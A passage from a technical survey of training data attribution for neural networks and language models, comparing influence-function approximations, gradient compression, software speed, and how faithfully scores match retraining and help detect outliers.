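and $\alpha r_j$ approaches $H^{-1}v$.

With a single parameter, α = 1, v = 1 and a curvature of 0.5, the steps give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 2. With a curvature of 0.01, the correct answer is 100, but ten steps reach only 10.5, and coming within 1 percent takes about 460. Adding damping of 0.01 would halve both the number of steps and the answer. Large networks have many nearly flat directions, so accurate results often take thousands of steps.

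At 1,000 steps per product, 100 queries take 100,000 Hessian multiplications. Computing self-influence for the 5 million sentences takes 5 billion. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) add in *Scaling Up Influence Functions* that LiSSA needs careful tuning, and that memory limits can force it to estimate the Hessian from one training example at a time, which makes the result less accurate.

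### Keeping only the steepest directions

Schioppa and colleagues approximately factor the Hessian by keeping only the few directions in which the loss curves most. They start with a random vector, repeatedly multiply it by the Hessian, and make each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. This procedure, Arnoldi iteration, yields a small matrix that acts like the Hessian within the space those vectors span. Its largest eigenvalues approximate those of the Hessian. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) gives 200 iterations and around 50 directions as typical settings.

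A gradient then shrinks to 50 numbers, and multiplying by the inverse Hessian means dividing each number by a curvature. Storing these numbers for the 5 million sentences takes 500 megabytes, and storing the directions takes about 12 gigabytes more. Computing self-influence then takes almost no further work. Schioppa and colleagues report that the method ran 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as LiSSA and ten times as fast as TracIn. They applied it to models with up to 300 million parameters, using 14 million images and 100 million sentence pairs.

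*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out the drawback that the largest curvatures of the Hessian become the smallest values of its inverse. The method therefore keeps the directions with the least weight in the influence formula and drops those with the most. The five-point regression has only two directions, with curvatures of about 53 and 0.75. With both, x = 1 has the highest self-influence, 0.70. With only the steeper one, the score of x = 1 falls to 0.02, fourth out of five, while that of x = 10 falls only from 0.42 to 0.35.

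Schioppa and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that an error in a nearly flat direction barely changes the training loss, and that noise in the estimated Hessian does the most damage in those directions. Other things being equal, a direction with a tenth of the curvature has 100 times the variance. The noise is a good reason to distrust flat directions, but the argument about training loss is weaker. An explanation concerns one query, and the query's loss can change considerably in a direction that hardly affects the average training loss.

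*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) later tested Arnoldi on a very small language model. Arnoldi gave poor estimates and needed about 120 times as much computation per pair as EK-FAC, the method that Grosse and colleagues used.

### Splitting the Hessian layer by layer

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps all the directions but simplifies how they interact. It uses a version of the Hessian with no negative eigenvalues, so damping always makes it invertible.

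In a linear layer, each token (a word or part of a word) contributes to the gradient the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. EK-FAC treats different layers as independent, and inputs as independent of output gradients. Under these assumptions, a layer's part of the Hessian splits into one matrix for inputs and another for outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full block of the Hessian would have 16 trillion entries, while the two matrices have 17 million in total.

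The eigenvalue correction makes this more accurate. The two matrices define 4 million directions, and EK-FAC measures the curvature along each one separately instead of inferring it from the matrices. This adds 4 million numbers, bringing the total to 21 million, or 5.25 times the number of weights in the layer. Grosse and colleagues needed a further simplification to fit their largest models in memory. They also left out the attention layers, through which tokens affect one another, so they could have missed some influence.

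Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of compute, but it is done only once per model. For the small model in the 2025 comparison, with about 1.6 million parameters under analysis, fitting took 1.17 hours and pairwise scoring then took 3.6 seconds. After the fit, an inverse-Hessian product takes roughly as much compute as a gradient. Computing self-influence for all n training examples is therefore practical, because the n products add only about as much work as the n gradients it already requires.

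EK-FAC doesn't remove the need to compute those gradients. Grosse and colleagues studied models with up to 52 billion parameters but could search only a fraction of the pretraining data.

### Storage and random projection

Saving the gradients would avoid recomputing them for each new query, but the full gradients of the 5 million sentences take up 124 million × 5 million × 2 bytes, or 1.24 petabytes. Grosse and colleagues note that for large models, reading gradients from disk is slower than recomputing them. Compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers reduces the total to about 41 gigabytes.

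Random projection is one way to compress the gradients. Each of the 4,096 numbers is a sum of all 124 million gradient entries with randomly chosen signs, and the inner product of two compressed gradients matches the original on average. For two unrelated gradients of length 1, it is typically off by $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. Among 5 million unrelated sentences, one or two would reach a similarity of 0.078 by chance. An unrelated sentence could therefore displace one with a true similarity of 0.05 from the top of an explanation.

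Compressing a gradient typically changes its squared length by no more than about 2 percent. Self-influence without the Hessian is this squared length, so compression affects outlier detection much less than it affects explanations of predictions.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, combine projection with a formula from linear regression. If φ(z) is the compressed gradient of example z, and Φ has the compressed training gradients as its rows, the score is an error term for the training example multiplied by

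$$\phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z)$$

This is the hat-matrix weight, with compressed gradients in place of feature vectors. The matrix to invert has only 4,096 rows and columns. Once it is inverted, a training example's leverage takes one more inner product, so scoring how atypical the example is requires little extra compute. The corresponding deletion formula has a denominator, like the 1 − h in least squares. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that Park and colleagues found they could drop this denominator without making the scores less predictive.

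The projection itself can be a bottleneck, since compressing one gradient from 124 million numbers to 4,096 takes about 500 billion multiplications. Storing the random signs is also impractical. Park and colleagues calculate that storing them would take more than 1 terabyte for a model with 300 million weights and 1,024 output numbers, so their program generates the signs in blocks as it goes.

LoGra, which Choe and colleagues introduced, projects gradients with much less computation and memory by compressing the two vectors in a layer's gradient before multiplying them, so it never has to compute the full gradient. It might reduce the 1,000 inputs to 64 numbers and the 4,000 output gradients to 64, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers for the layer. The two projection matrices together have 320,000 entries, compared with 16 billion for a direct projection to the same size.

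However, LoGra works only for layers whose gradients split into two vectors in this way, and its 4,096 numbers cover only one layer. At this setting, a model with half a billion parameters and 168 such layers would need 6.9 terabytes of storage for 5 million sentences. Smaller projections would save space but add noise.

TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues used to search 365 million web passages, combines several of these steps. It divides each gradient entry by the typical size recorded for it during training, compresses the result, corrects for curvature, and scales each vector to length 1. At about 65,000 numbers per passage and 2 bytes per number, the vectors would fill nearly 50 terabytes. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026) uses TrackStar with 5.68 million documents and OLMo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model.

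TrackStar's scores are cosines, so every example scores 1 against itself, and the diagonal of the score table can't be used to find atypical examples. A program can fix this by saving each vector's length before scaling it. This adds only one number per example, but the program has to do it while building the store.

Searching the store takes the least computation of any step. Comparing a query with 5 million vectors of 4,096 numbers takes about 20 billion multiplications, far fewer than compressing the query's own gradient by direct projection. For larger stores, a program can use an index that finds close matches without checking every vector. The index may miss the best match for an explanation, but this doesn't affect self-influence, which requires no search.

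### Measured speed in current software

In *DATTRI-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared their library of the same name with three others on models with half a billion to 110 billion parameters. The table shows how many 512-token training sequences each library scored per second using EK-FAC on four H200 processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each. A dash means the library ran out of memory.

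| Parameters | dattri-LLM | LogIX | Kronfluence | Bergson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 337 | 49.9 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| 3 billion | 116 | 25.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 14 billion | 38.6 | 12.2 | — | — |
| 32 billion | 16.1 | 6.9 | — | — |
| 110 billion | 5.6 | — | — | — |

At these rates, dattri-LLM would score 5 million sequences in about 12 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 10 days for the largest. Bergson and Kronfluence would take 58 days for the 3-billion-parameter model. These projections are rough because each test covered only 512 sequences and the time included fitting the curvature.

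Much of the gap comes from compression. dattri-LLM and LogIX reduced each layer to 64 by 64 numbers, while Bergson and Kronfluence fitted the curvature at full size. Liu and colleagues also ran a test without compression, using a 410-million-parameter model and 1,024 training sequences, and dattri-LLM's lead was much smaller. It took 223 seconds, compared with 278 for Bergson and 347 for Kronfluence.

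In the same test, dattri-LLM took 45 seconds without the Hessian, so curvature accounted for about four fifths of the full 223 seconds. Raising the number of queries from one to 16 added only 7 seconds, because the queries shared the training gradients and the fitted curvature. With the same increase in queries, Bergson's time rose from 278 to 461 seconds.

Memory limits which models a user can study. Processing one sequence at a time, EK-FAC on the 3-billion-parameter model used 12.9 gigabytes in dattri-LLM, 8.2 in LogIX, 73.7 in Kronfluence and 90.8 in Bergson. For the largest model, dattri-LLM used about 476 gigabytes across the four processors.

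The dattri-LLM library can save space without losing accuracy by storing a layer's inputs and output gradients separately instead of multiplying them. For the layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the separate vectors take 5,000 numbers per token, while the multiplied gradient takes 4 million for the whole text, so separate storage takes less space for texts shorter than 800 tokens. Separate vectors make each comparison slower for long texts, so the library estimates the computation for both methods and picks the one that needs less for each layer.

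Bergson can either store gradients on disk or score the training data as it streams past. Streaming takes little space and requires no compression, but the user has to specify the queries in advance. Quirke and colleagues could run plain inner products on a model with 72 billion parameters using a machine with eight A100 processors, but could run EK-FAC only on one with 14 billion.

Bergson can also confine the calculation to an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. For the same layer, a rank-8 adapter has 40,000 weights instead of 4 million. The scores then cover only the data used to train the adapter, not the original training data.

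Bergson's most computationally demanding method, MAGIC, works backwards through the entire training run to find how each example affected a query. The original version saves very few intermediate states but repeats much of the training. Quirke and colleagues added a version that saves more states and repeats less training. For a run of 10,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, the original version saves about 13 states and needs about 13 times as much computation as the new version, which saves 100 states.

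MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each query, so computing self-influence for a whole training set would take one pass per example. In a test by Liu and colleagues with GPT-2, 512 short training texts and 64 queries, MAGIC took 1,265 seconds, compared with 17 for dattri-LLM's EK-FAC and 34 for TrackStar. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, MAGIC ran out of memory on a processor with 183 gigabytes. Its advantage is accuracy, and the wait may be acceptable for a small fine-tuning run.

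### Scoring without gradients

Some questions about training data concern a general behaviour, such as flattering the user, rather than one particular output. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) represents a behaviour by a direction v in the feature vectors of one layer and estimates how each training example affects the model's feature vector along v. This uses the full influence formula, so it saves no time over ordinary influence functions. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 for ordinary influence functions.

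Kowal and colleagues reduce the computation by simplifying the formula in stages. They first replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. They then ignore how the parameters connect the query's features with the training example's. This leaves the inner product of v and the gradient of the training loss with respect to the features.

A method called Projection Difference replaces that gradient with something easier to compute. It subtracts the features of the model's own answer to a training prompt from the features of the answer in the training data, and takes the inner product of the difference with v. Vector Filter drops the model's own answer too, leaving

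$$v^\top a(z)$$

where a(z) is the feature vector of the training example. Projection Difference took 142 seconds, about 8 times as fast as influence functions. Vector Filter took 57 seconds, about 20 times as fast. The paper's claim of a speedup of more than ten times therefore holds only for Vector Filter.

Vector Filter is a similarity score, like the neighbour methods that compare feature vectors. It gives a high score to any flattering text, even if the model would have produced that text without training on it and so learned little from it. Projection Difference subtracts what the model would have produced anyway, but this requires the model to generate an answer to every training prompt. Neither method gives self-influence, because v describes one behaviour and is the same for all examples.

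Swapping the roles of the query and the training data also avoids the need for training-example gradients. The influence formula is symmetric, so the effect of a training example on a query equals the effect that training on the query would have on that example. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) notes that this reversal often reduces the computation needed.

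In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start with a text generated by the model and make two copies of that model. They train one copy for ten steps to lower its loss on the text, and the other for ten steps to raise it. Each step includes a rough correction for curvature that treats every parameter separately. They then compute each training example's loss under both copies and use the absolute difference as its score.

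On the five-point regression, one step of size 0.1 in each direction on the query x = 3, with the exact inverse Hessian, gives scores of 0.24 for x = 1, 0.06 for x = 2, 0.10 for x = 3, 0.23 for x = 4 and 0.04 for x = 10. These scores rank the examples in the same order as the influence function, with the outlier last, so the reversal changes the amount of compute needed without removing the error. The absolute value also discards the sign, so a user can't tell whether an example supports the output or opposes it.

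Computing a loss takes roughly a third of the work of computing a gradient, so for a single query, the reversal's two losses per training example take less work than one gradient. For 100 queries, the reversal takes 200 losses per example, while a method that shares or stores gradients still takes one gradient. Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that two full passes over the corpus per query are impractical for the largest models. They tested only small GPT-2-style models, with at most 230 million tokens of training text.

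Self-influence depends only on the example's own loss, so computing it would not require passes over the corpus. But each example would need its own 20 training steps, for a total of 100 million steps for the 5 million sentences.

The table below compares the methods for n training examples. For explanations, TRAK, LoGra and TrackStar do most of the computation when they build a reusable store.

| Method | One-off cost | Cost per query | Storage | Cheap self-influence? |
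|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | n + 1 training runs | Run n + 1 models | n + 1 models | Yes, after retraining |
| Datamodels | Thousands of training runs or more | Run every model and fit a formula | Every model | Yes, after retraining |
| TracIn | None beyond saving checkpoints | n gradients at each checkpoint | The checkpoints | Yes, no Hessian |
| LiSSA | None | One long iterative solution and n gradients | Very little | No, n solutions |
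| Arnoldi | About 200 Hessian multiplications | n short inner products with stored vectors | About 50 numbers per example, plus the directions | Yes |
| EK-FAC | One curvature fit | n gradients, shared within a batch of queries | Several times the model's size | Yes, after the fit |
| TRAK | n gradients and a costly projection | One gradient and a search | Often thousands of numbers per example | Yes |
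| LoGra | n gradients and a cheap projection | One gradient and a search | 4,096 numbers per layer and example at 64 by 64 | Yes |
| TrackStar | n gradients, projection and scaling | One gradient and a search | About 65,000 numbers per passage in Chang and colleagues' search | Only with the original lengths |
| MAGIC | A training run with saved states | One backward pass through training | The saved states | No, n backward passes |
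| Vector Filter | Finding the direction and n feature vectors | n short inner products per behaviour | One feature vector per example, if kept | Not available |
| Bidirectional optimization | One rough curvature estimate | 20 training steps and 2n losses | Two altered copies of the model | No, 20 steps per example |

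## Whether the scores match what retraining shows

A method can be fast enough for a large training set and still give wrong scores. To check whether scores are faithful, researchers change the training data, retrain the model and compare the result with what the scores predicted. This check has three common versions, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

### Three tests of faithfulness

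The most direct test is the Spearman rank correlation between the scores and the leave-one-out effects. This correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

For the query x = 3 in the five-point regression, the influence function's estimates have a fairly high rank correlation with the true effects (0.70), even though the most influential example, x = 10, has the smallest estimate. If we ignore the signs, the rank correlation is exactly 0.

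The linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK, removes many examples at once. It involves training models on random subsets of the data, often half of it, and recording each model's output for the query. The predicted output for a subset S is the sum of the scores of the examples in it:

$$\hat f(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\tau_i$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the estimated effect of including example i, so it has the opposite sign to the effect of removing it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, usually averaged over many queries.

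The five points have ten subsets of three. The table shows five of these subsets and the prediction at x = 3 from a line fitted to each.

| Inputs in the subset | Actual prediction | Sum of influence-function scores | Sum of exact leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3.00 | −0.20 | −0.35 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 3.00 | +0.29 | +0.36 |
| 1, 2, 10 | 1.93 | −0.35 | −0.96 |
| 2, 3, 10 | 2.58 | +0.01 | −0.42 |
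| 3, 4, 10 | 3.42 | +0.31 | −0.04 |

Over all ten subsets, the linear datamodeling score is 0.61 for influence functions and 0.88 for exact leave-one-out effects. Even the score for exact effects is below 1 because the effect of an example depends on which others are present, and adding up individual effects ignores this dependence.

The third test removes only the top-ranked examples and retrains, then compares the change with the effect of removing random ones. For the query x = 3, influence functions rank x = 1 first, and removing it changes the prediction by 0.40. The average change for the five points is 0.28 and the largest is 0.48, so influence functions do fairly well on this test too. Ranking x = 10 last doesn't affect the result. That may be good enough for someone who wants to see one influential example, but it isn't for someone looking for the source of an error.

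### A dispute about what influence functions estimate

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with retraining for networks of different sizes. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and their quality also depended on the regularization and on the query. This suggests that an influence-based explanation of a deep network's prediction may point to training examples whose removal would have little effect on that prediction.

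In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues agreed that the estimates match retraining poorly, but argued that much of the gap arises because leave-one-out retraining is the wrong comparison. Retraining starts from scratch, while influence functions start from the trained parameters, usually before training has reached a minimum, and use damping that keeps the parameters from moving far.

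Bae and colleagues described the quantity that influence functions do estimate, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. Let f(x, θ) be the model's output for input x. Give example z an extra weight of ε and find the parameters that minimize

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D\bigl(f(x_i,\theta),\,f(x_i,\hat\theta)\bigr)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2$$

D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output is from the old one on a scale set by the loss. For squared loss, it is the squared difference between the two predictions. The first term penalizes changes to the model's outputs on the training data, whether or not those outputs were right. The second term changes the weight of z, and the third, the damping term, keeps the parameters close ("proximal") to their trained values.

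When ε is 0, the trained parameters minimize this expression exactly, since both the divergence and the distance are zero there. This holds even if training stopped early, so the derivation of the influence function no longer requires a fully trained model. The curvature of the first term at the trained parameters is also never negative, and EK-FAC approximates this version of the Hessian.

Under this reply, a high score indicates that the trained model's answer to the query would change if the model gave less weight to z while keeping its other outputs much the same, but not necessarily that a model trained from scratch without z would answer differently.

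Outlier detection suffers less when the scores measure something other than the effect of retraining. If the loss on a mislabelled photograph can rise a lot without disturbing the model's other outputs, the other photographs do little to support its label. Bae and colleagues consider their function suitable for finding mislabelled examples as well as influential ones.

Their reply doesn't help with the five-point regression. For a least-squares line fitted without damping, setting ε to −1/5 gives exactly the line fitted without the example. The two questions therefore have the same answer, and influence functions still give the wrong answer for x = 10.

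### When the random seed matters more than the example

Retraining a network on the same data with a different random seed changes its initial parameters and the order of the examples, and so changes its predictions. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) found that this variation is often larger than the effect of removing one training example. They recommend explaining a prediction by training examples only if the examples influence it consistently across runs, which they found to be rare.

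Because of this noise, the leave-one-out test requires training many models. Suppose the probability of "malignant" for one photograph has a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs, and removing a certain training photograph lowers its average by 0.01. If we train k models with the training photograph and k without, the standard error of the difference is $0.10\sqrt{2/k}$. Reducing this to 0.005, half the size of the effect, takes 800 models of each kind. A low correlation between the scores and a single round of retraining may therefore be due more to noise in the retraining than to errors in the scores.

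Self-influence is much easier to measure because the effects can be large. For the earlier image with a memorization score of 0.88, training 20 models with the image and 20 without it would reduce the standard error to about 0.07. The linear datamodeling score is also less affected by noise, since removing half the training data usually changes a prediction much more than removing one example.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) studied how training data affect the whole distribution of a model's outputs across training runs. Removing an example might make predictions vary more between runs without changing their average, and a comparison of averages would miss this. They also derived influence functions from this setting without assuming a convex loss.

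The alternative is to fix the seed and the order of the data and study a single run. This suits explaining a deployed model, which came from one run. The average over many runs is more useful for deciding which examples to delete before the next training run.

### Following a single training run

MAGIC, which works backwards through a whole training run, takes the fixed-seed approach. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), who introduced the method, report that its predictions are close to the best achievable when they remove data and repeat the same run. They also report that earlier methods' estimates often correlated only weakly with the actual changes.

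MAGIC still computes a derivative, so if we trained the five-point regression to its best fit, MAGIC would underestimate the effect of removing x = 10 as badly as influence functions do.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured where the errors come from in related methods that are less exact. Their reference is the change in a query's loss after skipping an example at a single training step s and repeating all the other steps unchanged. The usual estimate of this change is

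$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top\Bigl[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\Bigr]\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step t, $H_t$ the Hessian for that step's batch, and T the end of training. Skipping the example shifts the parameters, and the product tracks how later steps shrink or enlarge that shift. With one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, every later step multiplies the shift by 0.8, so after ten steps only about 11 percent of it remains.

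This formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most modern networks are trained with AdamW, which uses running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient to set the size of each step. Skipping an example changes these averages as well as the parameters, and the changed averages affect later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version that tracks the changes to the parameters and both averages, which takes about three times the computation. The table shows its rank correlation with the actual changes at the highest and lowest learning rates they report.

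| Model and training data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
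| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correct optimizer helps in every case, but a correlation of 0.09, up from 0.015, is still too low to be useful in practice. After this correction, almost all the remaining error in the fully connected network came from estimating the parameter shift by linear extrapolation, and little came from rounding or small differences between repeated computations.

The best results for the MNIST networks come from runs that barely trained them. These runs had about 80 steps, and AdamW typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in one step. At a rate of 0.00001, most parameters would have moved by less than 0.001 in total. The Llama run was also very short. Its published settings give 64 steps, fewer than the 100 planned for warming up the learning rate. These correlations are probably better than they would be after a long training run.

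The accuracy of the scores also depends on how many training steps remain. Near the end of training, the AdamW formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates that Deng and colleagues tried on MNIST. Earlier in training, errors had more steps in which to accumulate. When the researchers used the scores to select training data, looking 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. An explanation is therefore more trustworthy when it points to an example the model saw late in training.

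They also derived a formula that predicts the size of the error for each example without retraining. Its rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89 on the two MNIST networks, so it could help identify scores a user shouldn't trust. In this formula, the error grows with the square of the disturbance an example causes, so an example that disturbs the parameters twice as much as another has about twice the estimated effect but about four times the error. Atypical training examples often cause large disturbances, so their scores may be among the least accurate.

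### Language models trained with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to decide which training data a good method should find. They chose four grammatical patterns and a collection of facts, and trained one language model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contained the pattern or fact. For queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the removed pattern or fact.

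Each query was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A training sentence's score was its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. The table gives the results for models trained on about 5 billion tokens, and its last column shows the best result from three influence methods.

| Pattern or fact | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Top ten with the property |
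|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | Up to 86% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | At most 51% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | At most 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | At most 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | At most 26% |

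The score for "himself" and "herself" is low even though removing those sentences reduced accuracy to chance. Word-overlap search, which ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, found the right sentences 100 percent of the time. This was easy because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun. Word overlap matched the best influence method on the "Which girls ran?" pattern and did worse in every other case.

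A sentence without the full pattern may still be a good explanation. "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn to prefer "himself" in "The boy hurt himself", and most of the sentences without the full pattern had such partial clues. For Wikipedia facts, 66 percent of the top ten sentences for one method mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France, and only 19 percent mentioned both. Sentences that mention only Paris might have taught the model to favour "Paris" as an answer, but a reader searching the top ten usually wouldn't find where the model learned that Paris is the capital of France.

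The experiment shows that removing all the sentences with a property matters. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't remove only the ten sentences a method selected and retrain, so we can't tell whether those ten matter more than others with the same property.

They used one random seed and small GPT-2-type models, and the single seed is a particular concern for facts. In the general corpus, the filtered model lost 52 of the 601 facts studied, but its accuracy fell by only 3.7 points, or about 22 facts, so it must have gained about 30 facts that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers, but a different data order could also produce them. If chance moves about as many facts in each direction, up to 30 of the 52 losses might have happened without filtering. Some queries would then have no right training sentences to find, and the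 methods would look worse than they are.

Another of their results suggests that the top ten can be useful even when the full ranking is unstable. They compared different ways of applying K-FAC (EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction) with scoring queries in compressed batches. On 16 query pairs per pattern, the rank correlation between the batched scores and the others was as low as 0.20, but the share of top-ten sentences with the property was at most 6 percentage points below that of the best version.

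### Methods that disagree with one another

Retraining takes too much compute to compare many methods on many models, but comparing the methods with each other takes less. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal features, feature vectors from a separate text model, or word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models on each of five data sets and compared the methods on 1,000 random documents per model.

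Methods from different families generally ranked the documents very differently, so they will probably select mostly different examples to explain the same prediction. Correlations between gradient methods and separate text models were negligible. When two rankings differ this much, at most one can be close to the ranking that retraining would give, and comparing them can't show which one, if either.

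Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only when both methods came from the same family. For methods from different families, it exceeded 0.65 only when word overlap was paired with separate text models.

Some pairs of methods, including plain gradient similarity and influence functions with a Hessian, had high accuracy on this test but almost no correlation between their rankings. Schoenegger and Roth take this as evidence that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents even if their full rankings differ. I doubt this, because a ranking consists of comparisons between pairs of documents. If two methods put 80 percent of random pairs in the same order, their rankings must correlate.

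A more likely explanation is that their test fits a separate model for each query, and this model can reverse the ranking. If two methods agree on 80 percent of pairs for half the queries and on 20 percent for the other half, the average correlation is zero but the test's accuracy is 0.80. A user wouldn't know when to reverse the ranking, so one method couldn't replace the other in an explanation.

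Their comparison of individual cases helps explain the disagreements. Word overlap often matched documents because they shared instructions or a standard prompt. Gradients and internal features sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about a model's knowledge cutoff. These texts had little in common, but both involve a model explaining why it won't or can't answer.

### Deleting examples or rewriting them

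If influence scores are faithful, deleting the most harmful examples or giving more weight to the most helpful ones should improve the behaviour in question. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They scored the fine-tuning data of four language models with EK-FAC, using 300 such questions as queries, and selected the 2.5 percent of examples with the most helpful or most harmful scores.

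Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, some in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. A test on refusing harmful requests gave a similar result. On one benchmark, the original model scored 0.792, and deleting either the most harmful or the most helpful examples lowered the score to 0.784.

Luo and colleagues then kept the questions in the selected examples but replaced the answers with refusals to answer. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable test questions that each model declined to answer after retraining.

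| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Most helpful rewritten | Most harmful rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting the selected examples worked better than rewriting random ones on every model, though only slightly better for the most harmful examples on Gemma. The models also declined to answer more questions that had answers. For OLMo2-7B with the most harmful examples rewritten, the share of its abstentions that were correct fell from 77 to 68 percent.

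The influence formula predicts the effect of changing an example's weight, and those predictions were poor. It doesn't cover rewriting an example's answer. The scores still helped find examples where a new answer would matter, perhaps because many of the selected questions were hard or impossible to answer. On OLMo2-1B, they did this better than training loss, gradient length, TRAK or a measure of unanswerability based on the model's internal features. The comparison didn't include a simple search for training questions with similar wording or meaning.

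For explanations, these results support telling a user that an example is relevant to a behaviour, but not that the behaviour would weaken without it. For data cleaning, a score that marks an example as harmful is a reason to inspect it and perhaps correct its answer, but it is weak evidence that deleting the example would help.

### How accurate an outlier score has to be

Most of these tests concern how training examples affect other inputs, not self-influence. A detector of atypical training examples also doesn't need to rank the normal examples correctly, as long as it ranks the outliers above them.

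In the five-point regression, a developer who chose a detector by its faithfulness would pick the worse one. Influence-function estimates of self-influence have a rank correlation of 0.70 with the actual rise in loss after removal, but they rank the outlier third, for an AUROC of 0.5. TracIn's scores have a rank correlation of only 0.40, because they rank x = 1 last when it should be second, but they rank the outlier first, for an AUROC of 1.

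Scores that match retraining exactly can still detect outliers poorly. In the example with the duplicated outlier, leaving out one copy of (10, 4) raises the squared loss on that point by only 0.17, compared with 1.49 for the point at x = 1 and 0.76 for the point at x = 4, so even exact self-influence has an AUROC of 0.5.

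## Whether the examples shown are useful to people

Retraining can show that a training example mattered to a prediction, but not whether a person learns anything from seeing it. The example might look relevant to the query, help the person predict or check the model's output, or improve a decision they make with the model's help. These are different kinds of usefulness, and studies often measure only one.

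A faithful example can fail to look relevant, to help people guess the prediction, and to help them decide whether to accept it. In the five-point regression, the distant example at x = 10 has the most influence on the prediction at x = 3, but it looks irrelevant. Its label of 4 doesn't help anyone guess that the line predicts 2.52, and it helps a user decide whether to accept 2.52 only if the user knows whether the 4 is a mistake. The example at x = 3 has less influence, but its label of 3 would give a user good reason to correct the prediction.

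Researchers can measure how well people understand a model by asking them to predict its output, a task called forward simulation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants practised on 20 cases with feedback and then predicted the model's answers to 20 more without feedback. The explanations were heatmaps that overlapped with the correct region by 55 to 100 percent, depending on the group. The same design would work for training examples if researchers replaced a known share of them with irrelevant ones.

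### Automatic tests of relevance

Studies with people are slow, so researchers also use automatic tests. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues ran three of them in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*:

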